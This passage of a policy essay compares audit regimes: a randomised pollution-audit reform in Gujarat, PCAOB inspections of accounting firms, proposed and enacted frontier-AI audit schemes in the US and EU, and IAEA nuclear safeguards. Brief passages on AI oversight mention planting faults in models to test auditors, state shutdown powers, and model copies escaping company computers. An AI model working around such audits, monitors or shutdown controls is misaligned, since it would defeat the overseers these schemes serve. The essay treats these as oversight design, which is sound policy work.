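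The trial covered all 473 eligible factories around the cities of Ahmedabad and Surat, most of them textile plants. The researchers randomly assigned 233 to a new system for two years and left the other 240 under the old one. The new system made four changes:

- The researchers assigned an auditor to each factory at random, and the factory had to accept it.
- A central pool paid the auditor a flat fee of 45,000 rupees, enough to cover the work and a small profit.
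- Engineers from independent colleges measured the same pollutants again after a random 20% of the auditors' visits, usually within a couple of weeks and without warning.
- In the second year, pay depended on how closely the auditor's figures matched the engineers'. The most accurate half earned 52,500 rupees per audit, the next quarter 40,000 and the least accurate quarter 35,000.

Near the end of the second year, the engineers also took measurements at a sample of factories under the old system, whose auditors did not know this might happen. The legal limit for airborne particles was 150 milligrams per cubic metre. The auditors had reported that 93% of the factories were within the limit, and that 73% were between three-quarters of the limit and the limit. The engineers found only 19% in that range and 59% above the limit. Across all pollutants, 56% of the engineers' readings met the legal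 standards, 29 percentage points lower than the share in the auditors' reports.

The new system reduced false reports of compliance by 23 percentage points, or about 80%, though auditors still placed 39% of the particle readings just below the limit, where the engineers found 14%. Many audit firms worked under both systems at once, and the same firms were 18 percentage points less likely to report a reading as compliant under the new one. The improvement therefore did not come from better auditors joining the scheme. These auditors became much more honest when honesty stopped costing them money, which is evidence against a theory Duflo and colleagues cite, that auditors with close ties to their clients find it psychologically impossible to be impartial.

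About six months after the last audits, pollution was 0.21 standard deviations lower at factories under the new system than at the others. The evidence for this is weaker than for the change in reporting. The estimate falls to between 0.11 and 0.14 if a few extreme readings are capped, and the reduction in air pollution was too small to distinguish from chance. The share of readings within the legal limits hardly rose, because the cuts came from the dirtiest factories, where the regulator was most likely to act on an accurate audit. It took its severest measures, such as cutting off a factory's electricity, in more than 70% of cases where pollution was over ten times the limit, but in fewer than 10% where it was less than 1.5 times the limit.

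Duflo and colleagues introduced the four changes as a package, so they cannot say how much each contributed. The pollution that auditors reported jumped by about 0.26 standard deviations when the bonus began, which suggests that the bonus had an effect, but something else may have changed at the same time. The trial also lasted only two years, and they warn that the engineers might eventually have started colluding with the auditors. They tentatively estimate that the reform cost about $1,300 per factory and produced benefits of $7,300.

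Gujarat adopted random assignment across the state in 2015. Software now picks the auditor and the factory pays a fixed fee, according to *Strengthening third-party audits to reduce pollution* by J-PAL, the researchers' own network. J-PAL gives no figures for how accurate the audits have been since. India's national rules of 2025 also assign auditors at random, according to Vision IAS's *Ministry of Environment, Forest and Climate Change notifies Environment Audit Rules, 2025* (2025). Down To Earth's *India notifies Environment Audit Rules, 2025 to bolster environmental compliance & governance* adds that a designated agency certifies the auditors and monitors their performance.

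### Why repeat business corrupts an audit

An auditor who depends on repeat business has a reason to report compliance even if no client ever asks for it. Let V be the profit from future work that she would lose by reporting a violation, p the chance that somebody catches a false report, and L what it would cost her to be caught. If she cares only about money, she will falsify the report whenever

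V > pL

Suppose an honest report would cost an auditor $300,000 of future work, and being caught lying would cost her $3 million. Then it pays to lie unless the chance of being caught is at least 10%. In Gujarat that chance was close to zero because the regulator hardly read the reports.

The reforms changed every term. Random assignment removed most of V, since the factory no longer decided who audited it next. The repeat measurements raised p. If each visit has a 20% chance of being repeated, and an auditor invents figures on ten visits, there is an 89% chance that the engineers will repeat at least one of them. The bonus and the better fee raised L, because a dishonest auditor had more to lose. The reforms also reinforced one another. A flat fee alone would not stop a factory from bribing its auditor, but repeat measurements make a bribe more expensive because the auditor is taking a greater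 risk.

Duflo and colleagues cite similar evidence from finance. Strobl and Xia compared the ratings that two credit-rating agencies gave the same companies. The companies paid one agency and investors paid the other. The ratings differed more where the company-paid agency probably had more business at stake.

The Facebook case shows that pressure on an auditor can distort an audit even when no figures are false. PwC may have reported accurately against criteria that were too weak. A randomly assigned assessor paid from a central pool would have reached the same conclusion if Facebook had still written the criteria. In Gujarat the law set the pollution limits, so the researchers only had to make the auditors measure honestly.

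### Would the same reforms work for AI?

AI companies still mostly choose their auditors, and some pay them, as Anthropic will pay Accenture. Brundage and colleagues want standard contract terms so that companies can't shop for a favourable auditor, and call for urgent work on other ways to pay auditors. A central pool would be fairly easy to set up. Every frontier developer could pay a levy, and a public body could spend it on audits. Removing payment does not reduce V to zero, though. METR takes no fee from Anthropic, but it would lose its access if the company ended the arrangement, and that access may matter more to it than a fee.

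Repeat measurement is the hardest part of the Gujarat audits to copy for AI. Two engineers who sample the same chimney a few days apart should get roughly the same number, but teams that test the same model for dangerous abilities may get very different results because one is more skilful or uses another method. An overseer who paid AI auditors to match a second team's findings would give them a reason to run the same tests as everyone else and leave out unusual discoveries.

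A second auditor can still check some parts of an AI audit in this way, by counting the same chips, reading the same compute logs, or drawing a new sample from the records of flagged requests to see whether staff reviewed them. These parts also rely least on judgement.

For the rest, an auditor's work can be checked in another way. Duflo and colleagues mention a theoretical proposal by Rahman in which the monitor's employer secretly changes something and sees whether the monitor reports it. They did not need this in Gujarat because pollution varies by itself. In AI, an overseer could give auditors models with planted faults, as Anthropic's researchers did in their experiments, and pay them according to how many faults they found. The auditors must not be able to tell these models from real ones. The developer would also have to help make the models without warning anyone, which is difficult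 to guarantee if it wants its auditor to do well.

The shortage of AI auditors is also a problem. In the first year of the trial, 42 audit firms worked among the 473 factories, and more wanted to join the new system than it could use. Only a handful of organisations are qualified to audit frontier AI, and some have ties to the companies. Random assignment could still help, because even with three auditors it stops a company from rewarding the most lenient one. But the threat of losing accreditation is much weaker with only three, since disqualifying one would remove a third of the auditing capacity, and this makes L in the formula smaller than it looks.

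Yearly assignments would probably be too short. Duflo and colleagues suggest longer terms where an auditor needs time to learn a client's business, and METR changed its mind several times over 11 weeks as it learned more about Anthropic. A fixed term of, say, four years, which the company could neither shorten nor extend, would give an auditor time to learn without having to please the company. She might still hope for a job at the company afterwards, which is why Brundage and colleagues also want waiting periods.

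### Auditing the auditors

The United States has another remedy for conflicts of interest in financial auditing. Companies still choose and pay their auditors, but the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB), which Congress created in 2002, inspects the auditors' work. It inspects audit firms with at least 100 listed clients every year and smaller ones at least once every three years, publishes a report on each inspection, and can discipline firms. A levy on listed companies and brokers funds the board, so in effect the inspectors are paid from a central pool.

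Inspectors examine the evidence behind some of a firm's audits. The most serious kind of deficiency means that the auditor did not have enough evidence for its opinion, though the accounts may still have been right. Inspectors mostly choose audits that look risky, so the rates below are probably higher than the rates for all of a firm's audits. The figures come from Ho and Flook's *Big Four firms show significant improvement in PCAOB audit inspection results*.

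| Share of inspected audits with a serious deficiency | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deloitte | 21% | 14% | 5% |
| EY | 37% | 28% | 5% |
| KPMG | 26% | 20% | 13% |
| PwC | 18% | 16% | 9% |
| Big Four combined | 26% | 20% | 8% |
| BDO | 86% | 60% | 34% |
| Grant Thornton | 54% | 48% | 33% |

Smaller audit firms often do worse. Inspectors found faults in 66% of the brokerage audits they examined in 2025, according to Bloomberg Government's *Majority of Brokerage Audits Flagged for Faults, Watchdog Says* (2026). Financial auditing has detailed standards and more than 20 years of inspections, yet many of the audits that inspectors chose still lacked enough evidence. New AI auditors are unlikely to do better if no one checks their work.

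Before the recent fall, the Big Four's combined rate rose from 12% in 2020 to 26% by 2022, according to Thomson Reuters' *Preliminary inspection results show improvement for large audit firms this year*. EY attributes its latest result to a $1 billion investment in technology and staff. A post on CLS Blue Sky Blog, *Are the Big Four Auditors’ PCAOB Inspection Results Too Good to Be True?* (2026), suggests that the inspectors may have become more lenient. If the earlier trend had continued, the combined rate for 2025 would have been 14 to 17%. The post puts the probability that chance alone explains the fall from 20% to 8% at 1 in 14,000.

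That calculation rules out luck, but not better audits or a different selection of audits to inspect. The evidence of leniency is circumstantial. The Securities and Exchange Commission, which oversees the PCAOB, has replaced all but one of its board members since President Trump returned to office. Canadian Accountant reports that the PCAOB's budget fell by 9% and its staff by about 5%. Bloomberg Law's *US Audit Enforcement Plunges Under Interim Watchdog Leader* (2026) reports that the board brought 37 disciplinary actions in 2025, down from 51, and that its fines fell by half. Firms can also ask the board to remove findings from a draft report, and the law keeps this process secret. A post on CLS Blue Sky Blog notes that the board dated last year's four reports on the same day and this year's up to nine weeks apart. This could mean that some firms contested their findings, though the post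 calls this speculation.

In *PCAOB Inspection Reports* (2026), the Center for Audit Quality, which represents the audit profession, interprets the decline as a sign of meaningful progress but cautions that inspections are not a comprehensive assessment of a firm. Both explanations may be partly right, and the published rates are not enough to distinguish between them.

Brundage and colleagues want an AI equivalent of the PCAOB, a nonprofit that could revoke an auditor's accreditation and whose standards would need government approval. It would have far fewer audits to inspect. The PCAOB examined 64 audits at each of the Big Four in 2025, while all the frontier developers together might have a dozen a year. A deficiency rate from so few audits would mean little, so the inspectors would have to review every audit and publish their findings on each. They could also avoid the PCAOB's current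 problem by reporting how many draft findings they dropped after an auditor objected, and why.

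## The White House Accord and the audit laws

In July 2026, Illinois became the first American state to require outside audits of frontier AI developers. In September, California's governor signed two laws that regulate the auditors but do not require any company to hire one. On 29 September, President Trump and the leaders of six technology companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a voluntary commitment that includes outside audits. "Super intelligence" is Trump's new name for AI, which he ordered federal agencies to adopt the same day. The European Union uses some outside evaluation and has a regulator that can examine models itself. The table compares these schemes as they stood in early December 2026. It omits New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act, which does not require annual outside audits, according to Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises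 the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026).

| | White House Accord | Illinois SB 315 | California SB 813 | EU AI Act and Code of Practice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who must have an audit? | Nobody by law; six companies have promised one | Developers with revenue above $500 million and a model above 10^26 operations | Nobody | No yearly audit; companies that sign the Code promise outside tests of their riskiest models |
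| Against what standard? | Whether the company's controls work as the company intended | The law's requirements and the company's own safety framework | Still to come; the state is writing criteria for auditors | The duties in the Act and the Code |
| Who selects the auditor? | The company | The company | The company | The company, but the Commission can appoint its own experts |
| What access does the scheme guarantee? | None | All materials "reasonably necessary", under the company's security rules | None | The Commission can demand documents and access to the model |
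| Who sees the report? | A committee of the company's board | The public and state officials, with redactions | The law does not say | The Commission |
| What follows a bad one? | The committee should make sure the company fixes the problem | Fines of up to $1 million, then $3 million, if the company broke the law or its own framework | Nothing automatic | The Commission can fine the company or restrict the model |

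### Controls that work "as intended"

The Accord's signatories are Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia, according to Infosecurity Magazine. Each promised four layers of controls and audits, and Republic World's *‘Morally Binding’ But Voluntary* quotes most of the text. The first layer is a set of internal controls that monitor what the models can do and how they behave, particularly in cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical threats, and keep them from hacking other systems. Second, an internal team checks that these controls work. Third, an "independent external auditor or evaluator" also checks them. Fourth, an independent committee of the board receives all the reports and makes sure the company fixes the problems.

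The outside auditor has to assess whether the controls are "operating as intended", and the company decides what is intended. Suppose a company designs a filter to block requests for complete cyberattack instructions but allow questions about single steps. If the filter did this, the auditor would have to report that it was operating as intended, even if a user could assemble the attack one question at a time. PwC was in much the same position when it judged Facebook's privacy controls by criteria that Facebook had written.

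Companies also have more discretion because they can choose between an "auditor" and an "evaluator". A company could keep its promise by hiring a team to read its records and interview its staff for months, or by paying for a week of tests on a released chatbot. The National Law Review notes that the Accord sets no auditor qualifications, independence test, audit methods or duty to publish. The Accord also does not specify what the board committee must do when an auditor finds something serious. The companies have agreed to meet regularly to develop standards, which may fill some of these gaps, but they would then be writing the rules for their own audits.

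Some of the Accord's critics work for firms that sell audits. Avani Desai, chief executive of Schellman, which provides accredited AI assurance, calls in *Schellman CEO* (2026) for minimum qualifications, disclosure of conflicts of interest and independent reviews of assessors' work. Patrick Sullivan of A-LIGN, another audit firm, is associated with a similar article, Federal News Network's *I audit tech companies for a living* (2026), which argues that a credible market protects careful auditors from cheaper, careless ones. Both firms would probably gain from such rules. Accreditation favours firms that already have it, and it might shut out groups such as METR that know the models much better. But the gaps the two articles describe are real, and The National Law Review found the same ones.

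On 3 December, the six companies agreed with Trump's AI task force to form an internal team and hire an external auditor by 31 December 2026, according to The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*. They also committed to having minimum standards for their internal controls by 31 January 2027, and "will aim" to have their board committees meet by then to review compliance.

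The auditors are therefore due a month before the standards. They could use January to learn how the companies work. But if they help write the controls, they will later be checking their own work, a conflict that Desai warns about. The companies also gave themselves only four weeks to hire auditors, although few organisations are qualified and all six companies need one at the same time.

A company that misses these dates breaks no law. The Accord imposes no penalties and assigns no agency to supervise it. Trump called it "morally binding" and said AI companies should police themselves. The task force, which he named the Super Intelligence Force, has used stronger language, warning companies that "a failure to take responsibility will not be tolerated". Stan (2026), in *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock*, reports that the task force has a working group on the Accord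 and is building a system for companies to report incidents. It discussed no new rules at its first official meeting on 15 October. That meeting began a 120-day period, ending in mid-February 2027, for the task force to settle how the government should handle the technology.

The public may not learn the audits' results. A June executive order had already promised a voluntary federal assessment scheme, and MLex (2026) reports that the administration was criticized for keeping the scheme's details private. Smaller developers were among those unhappy about this, according to *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren't happy* (Nolan, 2026). If the Accord works the same way, customers will have to rely on each company's description of its own audit.

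### What an Illinois auditor could check

Governor JB Pritzker signed the Illinois law on 6 July 2026. It takes effect on 1 January 2027, but the audits begin a year later, according to Skadden's *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026). The details here come from the engrossed version of the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, which predates final passage. The bill counts all the computing used to make a model, including later fine-tuning, towards the threshold of 10^26 operations. This solves part of the problem with Suleyman's question about the size of a company's latest model, although the bill does not mention failed training runs.

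Each of these developers must publish a safety framework and follow it. The framework must explain, among other things, how the company decides that a model is dangerous, what safeguards it then applies, how it protects unreleased models from theft, and how it manages the risks of internal use. Once a year, an auditor reports whether the company has "substantially complied" with the framework and with the law's other duties on safety and disclosure. The auditor must also assess the company's internal controls in detail and describe any material deviations.

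The bill lists the topics a company's framework must cover but lets the company decide what to say about them. A company could set its danger threshold so high that no model would reach it for years, and the auditor could truthfully report that the company had followed its framework. The main protection against this is that anyone can read the framework and object that the threshold is too high. If the company makes a material change, it must publish the new version and justify it within 30 days. It must also avoid materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, which the bill defines as a risk of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage, from a single incident.

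The auditor has a right to "all materials reasonably necessary", including unredacted versions of what the company has published. This is much more than the Accord guarantees, but it is unclear whether "materials" includes interviews with staff or the chance to test a model, and the bill does not name anyone to settle disputes over access quickly. The company can require the auditor to work on its premises and forbid her to copy documents or take notes. These are reasonable ways to protect secrets, but they could make a large investigation impractical. The investigators at OpenAI needed an AI system to read about 1,300 very long transcripts, and an auditor who could not copy such records would have to rely on whatever tools the company gave her.

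The company chooses and pays the auditor. The fee must not depend on the result, and neither side may have a "financial interest" in the other, a term the bill does not define. Accenture could probably audit Anthropic if the term covers only shares, but could not if it also covers selling products based on Anthropic's models. Either way, the company hires an auditor every year and can replace one it dislikes, so the auditor has the same reason to please the client as auditors in Gujarat had before the reforms there.

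Within 30 days of receiving the report, the company must publish a summary and a redacted copy, and describe what it removed and why. It can redact trade secrets and anything that would endanger its cybersecurity, public safety or national security. The state's attorney general and emergency management agency also receive the redacted copy. They can ask for access to the report, but the bill allows redactions there too. Another clause exempts unredacted audit reports held by these officials from freedom of information requests, so the drafters evidently thought officials might sometimes have them. If officials normally see only what the public sees, they will know much less than bank regulators do. The bill also gives the auditor no explicit right to publicly object to a redaction, a right METR has at Anthropic.

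A bad report carries no penalty in itself, but the attorney general can use it as evidence that the company broke its own framework. A court can then impose a civil penalty of up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one. For the smallest company that the audit rule covers, $1 million is 0.2% of annual revenue. Brundage and colleagues expect a moderate-assurance audit to cost roughly the same amount, so a company that skipped its first audit might save as much as it paid in fines. The damage to its reputation would probably deter it more than the fine. The bill does not allow the state to stop a company from using a model, whatever an auditor finds.

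The employee provisions may help most with completeness. A company must not punish staff who work on safety incidents for telling the state about a serious danger or a violation of the law, and it must give them an anonymous way to report problems internally. Developers must also send summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use to the state, normally every three months. An auditor could compare these summaries with the company's records, but she would probably need an employee to tell her about a project that appeared in neither.

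### California regulates the auditors

California, by contrast, has started with the auditors. SB 813 gives a state agency until 1 January 2028 to write the criteria and application requirements for auditors seeking state designation as independent verification organisations. The agency must consider their technical expertise, how they manage conflicts of interest, and whether they are free of the assessed company's control. It must also develop procedures for suspending auditors, for example if they misrepresent something in a report or let their cybersecurity lapse, according to GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026). A companion law, AB 1405, creates a public registry of AI auditors with standards for independence, transparency and integrity, according to CIO Dive. Governor Gavin Newsom has since accelerated implementation of both laws.

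Neither law describes what a safe model or an adequate safeguard looks like, which is the standard auditors most need. According to a California State Assembly analysis, an earlier draft of SB 813 would have created a commission to write two sets of standards, one for meeting California's legal requirements and a stricter one for companies that wanted to show they were well above the minimum. The final law has no such commission. Instead, the agency will consider existing standards and convene working groups that include AI safety experts and engineers from competing AI companies.

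SB 813 explicitly does not require developers to hire one of these auditors. State senator Jerry McNerney, who wrote it, calls it a voluntary framework in his announcement on the California State Senate website. The law does give companies one reason to take part. If someone sues a developer over harm that its AI caused, an audit under a recognised standard counts as relevant evidence, though not conclusive. This is a much smaller reward than the protection from lawsuits that Scholl criticised in Fathom's plan, so companies have less to gain from a superficial audit. The provision could matter soon, because California's attorney general is suing OpenAI over cyberattacks by its agents, and similar cases may follow.

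The approved auditors must report each year to the agency and California's legislature on their methods, funding and governance. They do not have to report what they found at any company, so lawmakers may not learn whether a developer has passed.

The Illinois and California laws would work better together, because Illinois requires audits but has no system for approving auditors, while California will approve auditors but not require anyone to hire them. A developer that needs an audit in Illinois could choose one of California's approved auditors, whose designation would be good evidence of the "demonstrated competence" that Illinois requires. New York's law, which requires developers to publish information about their safety practices and report incidents, adds less. Cooley's *Illinois SB 315 signals next phase of AI regulation* (2026) contrasts this reliance on companies' own documents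 with independent verification in Illinois.

### Europe's regulator can look for itself

Cooley puts parts of the EU's AI Act in the same category as the New York law. The Act has stricter rules for general-purpose models that may pose systemic risks, and it presumes that a model falls into this group if its training took more than 10^25 operations, a tenth of the Illinois threshold. The developer has to test such a model, including by trying to make it misbehave, but the Act does not require an outsider to do the testing. Companies can sign the Code of Practice to help show that they comply. Signatories promise to bring in independent evaluators unless the model is similar to one already shown to be safe enough or they cannot find anyone qualified.

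Since 2 August 2026, the European Commission has been able to enforce the EU's rules for general-purpose models. It can demand documents and evaluate a model itself or appoint independent experts to do so, with access that can extend to the source code. It can also restrict a model or withdraw it from the European market, and fine the developer up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. For a company with $10 billion in revenue, the limit would be $300 million, compared with $1 million for a first violation in Illinois. However, the Commission has no duty to examine every company each year.

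The EU's Digital Services Act requires yearly audits of very large online platforms. The platforms choose and pay their auditors, who give a positive opinion, a positive one with comments, or a negative one. If the opinion is not positive, the platform has a month to adopt the auditor's recommendations or explain why it won't. The Commission can also investigate a platform directly. In December 2025 it fined X €120 million for misleading users with its blue ticks, faults in its public archive of advertisements, and obstructing researchers' access to public data. The Commission had opened that investigation two years earlier, before any platform had published an audit under the law, so the audits cannot have prompted it. This case is a reason to give a regulator powers of its own, though one case does not prove that the audits are useless.

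### Assigned auditors and a shutdown power

On 18 November 2026, a panel of four experts that Newsom had convened recommended much stronger rules for California. Its members were Alondra Nelson, who ran the White House science office under President Biden, Stanford professor Rob Reich, former technology executive Jason Goldman, and Johns Hopkins professor Gillian Hadfield. They want the state to require independent tests of AI models and to license the auditors, according to Jefferson Public Radio's *Newsom touts an AI kill switch to halt dangerous OpenAI, Anthropic releases*. Auditors who were no longer independent or expert enough would lose their licences.

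The panel also suggests that the state consider assigning auditors to companies. Rif Saurous of METR gave a good reason for this at a California Senate hearing in October, saying auditors were "under soft pressure to maintain good relationships with the [AI] labs". METR takes no fees from the labs, so the pressure comes from its need for access. If the state assigned auditors, a company could not punish a critical one by inviting another next time. The company could still be slow to answer questions, so the state would have to guarantee access too.

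The panel proposes a surcharge on the fees that AI companies pay to auditors, to fund CalCompute, a public computing project. This could work against the panel's other recommendations, because a company that bought a longer and more thorough audit would pay a larger surcharge. A fixed levy on every large developer would raise the same money without this effect.

The panel's best-known proposal would let California order an emergency shutdown when a company refuses to contain a dangerous system. The state could then stop a model after an auditor's warning, which no official can do under the existing American schemes. This would only work if officials heard about the danger quickly, so the panel also wants companies to report critical safety incidents within 48 hours instead of 15 days. Companies would also have to show that they can shut their models down. A shutdown order could do little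 about a copy that had already left the company's computers.

The recommendations have no legal effect yet. Governor-elect Xavier Becerra has promised to move quickly on incident reporting and shutdown powers, and legislators could introduce bills from 7 December. Anthropic welcomed the report for advancing the discussion of independent evaluation but did not endorse every part of it.

### Should audits be compulsory?

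Vice President JD Vance said at the Accord's launch that the Trump administration prefers to work with AI companies instead of regulating them (Robles, 2026, *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord*). The Accord starts from the view that every company is responsible for developing its own technology safely. Mark Zuckerberg of Meta wrote in a post that the companies' commitments were "a significant positive step" and should make people more confident in the technology (The Western Journal, 2026, *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders*). Basu described the terms less favorably, as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves" (2026, *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*).

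Speed is a good argument for the voluntary approach. If the companies keep to the dates they agreed in December, each will have an auditor a full year before the Illinois requirement begins. The voluntary approach is also more flexible than detailed technical rules, which could be obsolete soon after a legislature passed them. But a law can be flexible too if it requires an audit and leaves the methods to the auditor, as Illinois has done. The National Law Review suggests that a duty to have effective controls and independent tests may stay useful longer than rules about how to build a model.

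Supporters of compulsory audits think voluntary promises don't protect the public enough. State senator Mary Edly-Allen, who sponsored the Illinois law, wants safeguards in place "before a preventable catastrophe occurs", according to the Illinois Senate Democrats' *Edly-Allen's landmark AI safety law to address catastrophic risks*. Newsom accuses Trump of leaving regulation "up to the companies themselves". McNerney argues that states must act because Washington is "unable or unwilling" to.

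A voluntary scheme also depends on the cooperation of the companies that least want an audit, which can decline to join or leave when an auditor finds a problem that is expensive to fix. Microsoft, whose AI division Suleyman runs, has not signed the Accord. The Illinois law would cover any developer above its thresholds, whether or not it had made a voluntary commitment.

A compulsory audit can still be weak. Facebook's privacy assessments were compulsory, but they measured the company against criteria it had chosen. A law that copied the Accord word for word would have the same weakness. I expect a voluntary audit with deep access and a critical public report to reveal more than a compulsory one that only confirmed the company had followed a vague framework. The advantage of a law is that it can set the standard, the access and the choice of auditor before anyone knows what the audit will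 find. So far, Illinois has done this only for access, and only in part.

Some developers want legislation. OpenAI and Anthropic supported the Illinois law and both California laws, and MLex reports that they argued for new standards as their systems become more capable. They may also prefer rules that bind their competitors. Both are still pressing Congress to act. In June, OpenAI's *A blueprint for a federal framework* argued that the federal government has advantages no company can match, including classified intelligence, secure computing facilities and expertise on chemical, biological and nuclear weapons. An Illinois state agency would also lack most of these, and would have difficulty judging whether an auditor had properly tested a model's ability to help with a biological weapon.

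A federal law could replace the state audits or add to them. Illinois would let developers comply with federal rules instead of its own, but only if those rules required audits at least substantially equivalent to the state's. The Accord would not qualify, because it requires nothing. In Congress, where Democrats won both chambers in November, Representative Lori Trahan is rewriting a bill called the FRONTIER Act. The new version would override only less strict state laws, according to *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026). It would also require disclosures and audits of recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems help build their successors with little human involvement. Anthropic removed most of METR's strongest evidence on a closely related question from the report published in November. Under such a law, Congress could decide who else sees evidence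 like this.

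## Nuclear inspections: Iraq, North Korea, South Africa and Iran

A legislature can make a company admit auditors, but nobody has that power over a state, so nuclear inspectors mostly work under treaties that states have chosen to sign. The main one is the Non-Proliferation Treaty, in force since 1970. It recognises five nuclear powers, and every other member promises not to build nuclear weapons and to let the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which reports to the United Nations, check all its nuclear material. The Agency calls these checks safeguards.

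Nuclear inspectors start with a great advantage. Nobody can build a nuclear weapon without plutonium or highly enriched uranium, and inspectors can count and weigh both. (Inspectors of biological weapons have no comparable material to count, while proposals for checking a state's AI development would count chips.)

### How inspectors check a declaration

The state first declares its nuclear material and the design of every plant that handles it. Inspectors walk through the plants to check for pipes or doors that are missing from the drawings. Each plant keeps accounts of the material it receives, ships and holds. The inspectors compare these accounts with the state's reports, count items such as fuel rods, and weigh and sample some of the containers.

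Between visits, inspectors from the International Atomic Energy Agency rely on seals and cameras. If the seal on a container is intact and the camera recorded nobody near it, they can assume that the contents are the same as last time. The Agency calls this continuity of knowledge. It saves a lot of measuring, but a single gap in the record can be enough to lose it.

Since the 1990s, inspectors have also taken environmental samples by wiping surfaces with cotton cloths. A laboratory can find microscopic particles of uranium on a cloth and measure how much of each is uranium-235, the form that a bomb needs. Natural uranium contains 0.7%, fuel for most power stations up to about 5%, and weapons-grade uranium around 90%. Enrichment raises this share, usually in fast-spinning machines called centrifuges. If a plant has declared that it enriches to no more than 5%, a particle at 60% contradicts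 the declaration, but the test does not show how the particle got there. When inspectors found highly enriched particles in Iran in 2003, Iran said they had arrived on second-hand parts from Pakistan, and the Agency's tests largely supported this.

The IAEA aims to detect the loss of a "significant quantity" of nuclear material, roughly the amount needed for one bomb, before a state could build the bomb. A significant quantity is 8 kg of plutonium, or highly enriched uranium containing 25 kg of uranium-235. A state could turn such material into a weapon within weeks, so inspectors should normally verify it every month.

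### Eight kilograms in eight tonnes

At the end of each accounting period, the inspectors calculate how much material is missing from a plant:

material unaccounted for = opening stock + receipts − shipments − closing stock

This is the same calculation used to find the second warehouse. Boxes can be counted exactly, but a plant that extracts plutonium from used reactor fuel handles it dissolved in acid, and every measurement is slightly wrong. Some plutonium also sticks to the equipment. At a fuel plant in Tokai, Japan, about 70 kg had built up this way by 1994.

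Suppose a plant handles 8,000 kg of plutonium a year with a combined measurement error of 1%, so the standard error of the balance is 80 kg. If the plant opened the year with 500 kg, received 8,000, shipped 7,900 and closed with 560, then 40 kg is unaccounted for. That is enough for five bombs, but it is only half the standard error, so it could easily be a measurement error.

The inspectors have to decide how large a gap justifies an alarm. An alarm amounts to suspecting a government of stealing bomb material, so they might accept a false one only 5% of the time. If the errors follow a normal distribution, they should raise it when the gap exceeds 1.645 standard errors:

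alarm threshold = 1.645 × 80 ≈ 132 kg

A real loss of exactly 132 kg would trigger the alarm only half the time, because measurement errors could push the calculated gap either way. To be caught 95% of the time, the loss has to lie another 1.645 standard errors above the threshold:

detectable loss = (1.645 + 1.645) × 80 ≈ 263 kg

That is about 33 significant quantities. If the state took 8 kg, the chance of an alarm would rise only from 5% to about 6%. To catch an 8 kg loss 95% of the time, the inspectors would need to cut the standard error to 2.4 kg, or 0.03% of what the plant handles.

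These figures are illustrative, but the problem is real. *Can nuclear fuel production in Iran and elsewhere be safeguarded against diversion* describes a 1990 paper in which Marvin Miller of MIT found that the IAEA could not meet its detection goals at large plutonium plants. The Nuclear Proliferation Prevention Project's *IAEA Cannot Safeguard Nuclear Facilities against Theft, Diversion of Bomb-Grade Material* (2014) reached a similar conclusion and called for a halt to the spread of such plants.

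Balancing the accounts every month would help. The plant would handle about 667 kg between balances, and if the error stayed at 1%, inspectors would catch a loss of 22 kg in one month 95% of the time. But with 12 tests a year, each with a 5% chance of a false alarm, the chance of at least one false alarm is 46%. A state could also take less than a kilogram a month and have enough for a bomb within a year.

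Containment and surveillance rely on the fact that anyone who takes plutonium must get it out of the building. Inspectors can put cameras and radiation detectors at the exits and seal the finished plutonium in a store. They can then look for a broken seal or an unexplained movement instead of having to find a discrepancy of 8 kg in 8,000 kg.

This works only if inspectors know every way out, which is why they check the drawings so carefully. It also doesn't reduce the measurement error. If the cameras fail for a night, inspectors can recount sealed canisters in a store, but in the part of the plant where plutonium flows through pipes, they must again rely on a method that might miss enough plutonium for dozens of bombs.

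### Iraq: the buildings next door

Iraq joined the treaty in 1969. During the 1980s, inspectors visited its nuclear research centre at Tuwaitha, near Baghdad, about twice a year. They checked the reactor fuel that Iraq had declared and found it in order.

Iraqi scientists were meanwhile working on enrichment in other buildings at Tuwaitha, and the government was building a larger, undeclared plant at Tarmiya. Thousands of people worked on the programme. Routine inspections covered only agreed points in declared facilities, so the inspectors had neither a reason nor a routine right to enter the other buildings. The Agency could in theory request a special inspection elsewhere, but it had little information to base one on.

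The programme came to light because Iraq lost the Gulf War in 1991. The UN Security Council then ordered it to reveal its weapons programmes and let inspectors go anywhere. Satellite images and a defector helped the inspectors. In June, a team photographed trucks carrying enrichment equipment away from a site while Iraqi guards fired over the inspectors' heads. Iraq admitted to the programme the following month.

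In the earlier inspections, inspectors had correctly found that the declared fuel was still there. They had learned almost nothing about whether Iraq had declared everything, yet many governments treated the clean results as a sign that it had no weapons programme.

Even the inspectors' correct finding was less reassuring than it seemed. In August 1990, after invading Kuwait, Iraq began a plan to extract highly enriched uranium for a bomb from the fuel the inspectors were checking. The Gulf War interrupted this plan, which the inspectors learned about only in 1995, after Saddam Hussein's son-in-law defected. Their visits were six months apart, so Iraq might have had time to take the fuel before anyone noticed.

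### What the Additional Protocol added

The Agency's governing board responded to Iraq in stages. In 1992, it confirmed that the Agency could demand special inspections at places a state had not declared. It also asked states to report a new nuclear facility as soon as they decided to build it. Under the old rule, known as Code 3.1, a state could normally wait until 180 days before nuclear material arrived, when the plant might be almost finished.

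Broader changes needed the consent of each state. In 1997, the board approved a model agreement, the Additional Protocol, which a state can add to its existing safeguards. The state must then declare much more than nuclear material, including uranium mines, research on making nuclear fuel, factories that make centrifuge parts, exports of specialised equipment, and what happens in every building on a nuclear site. These declarations give inspectors more ways to notice that something is missing. If a factory has made parts for 1,000 centrifuges and the declared plants contain 600, inspectors can ask about the other 400.

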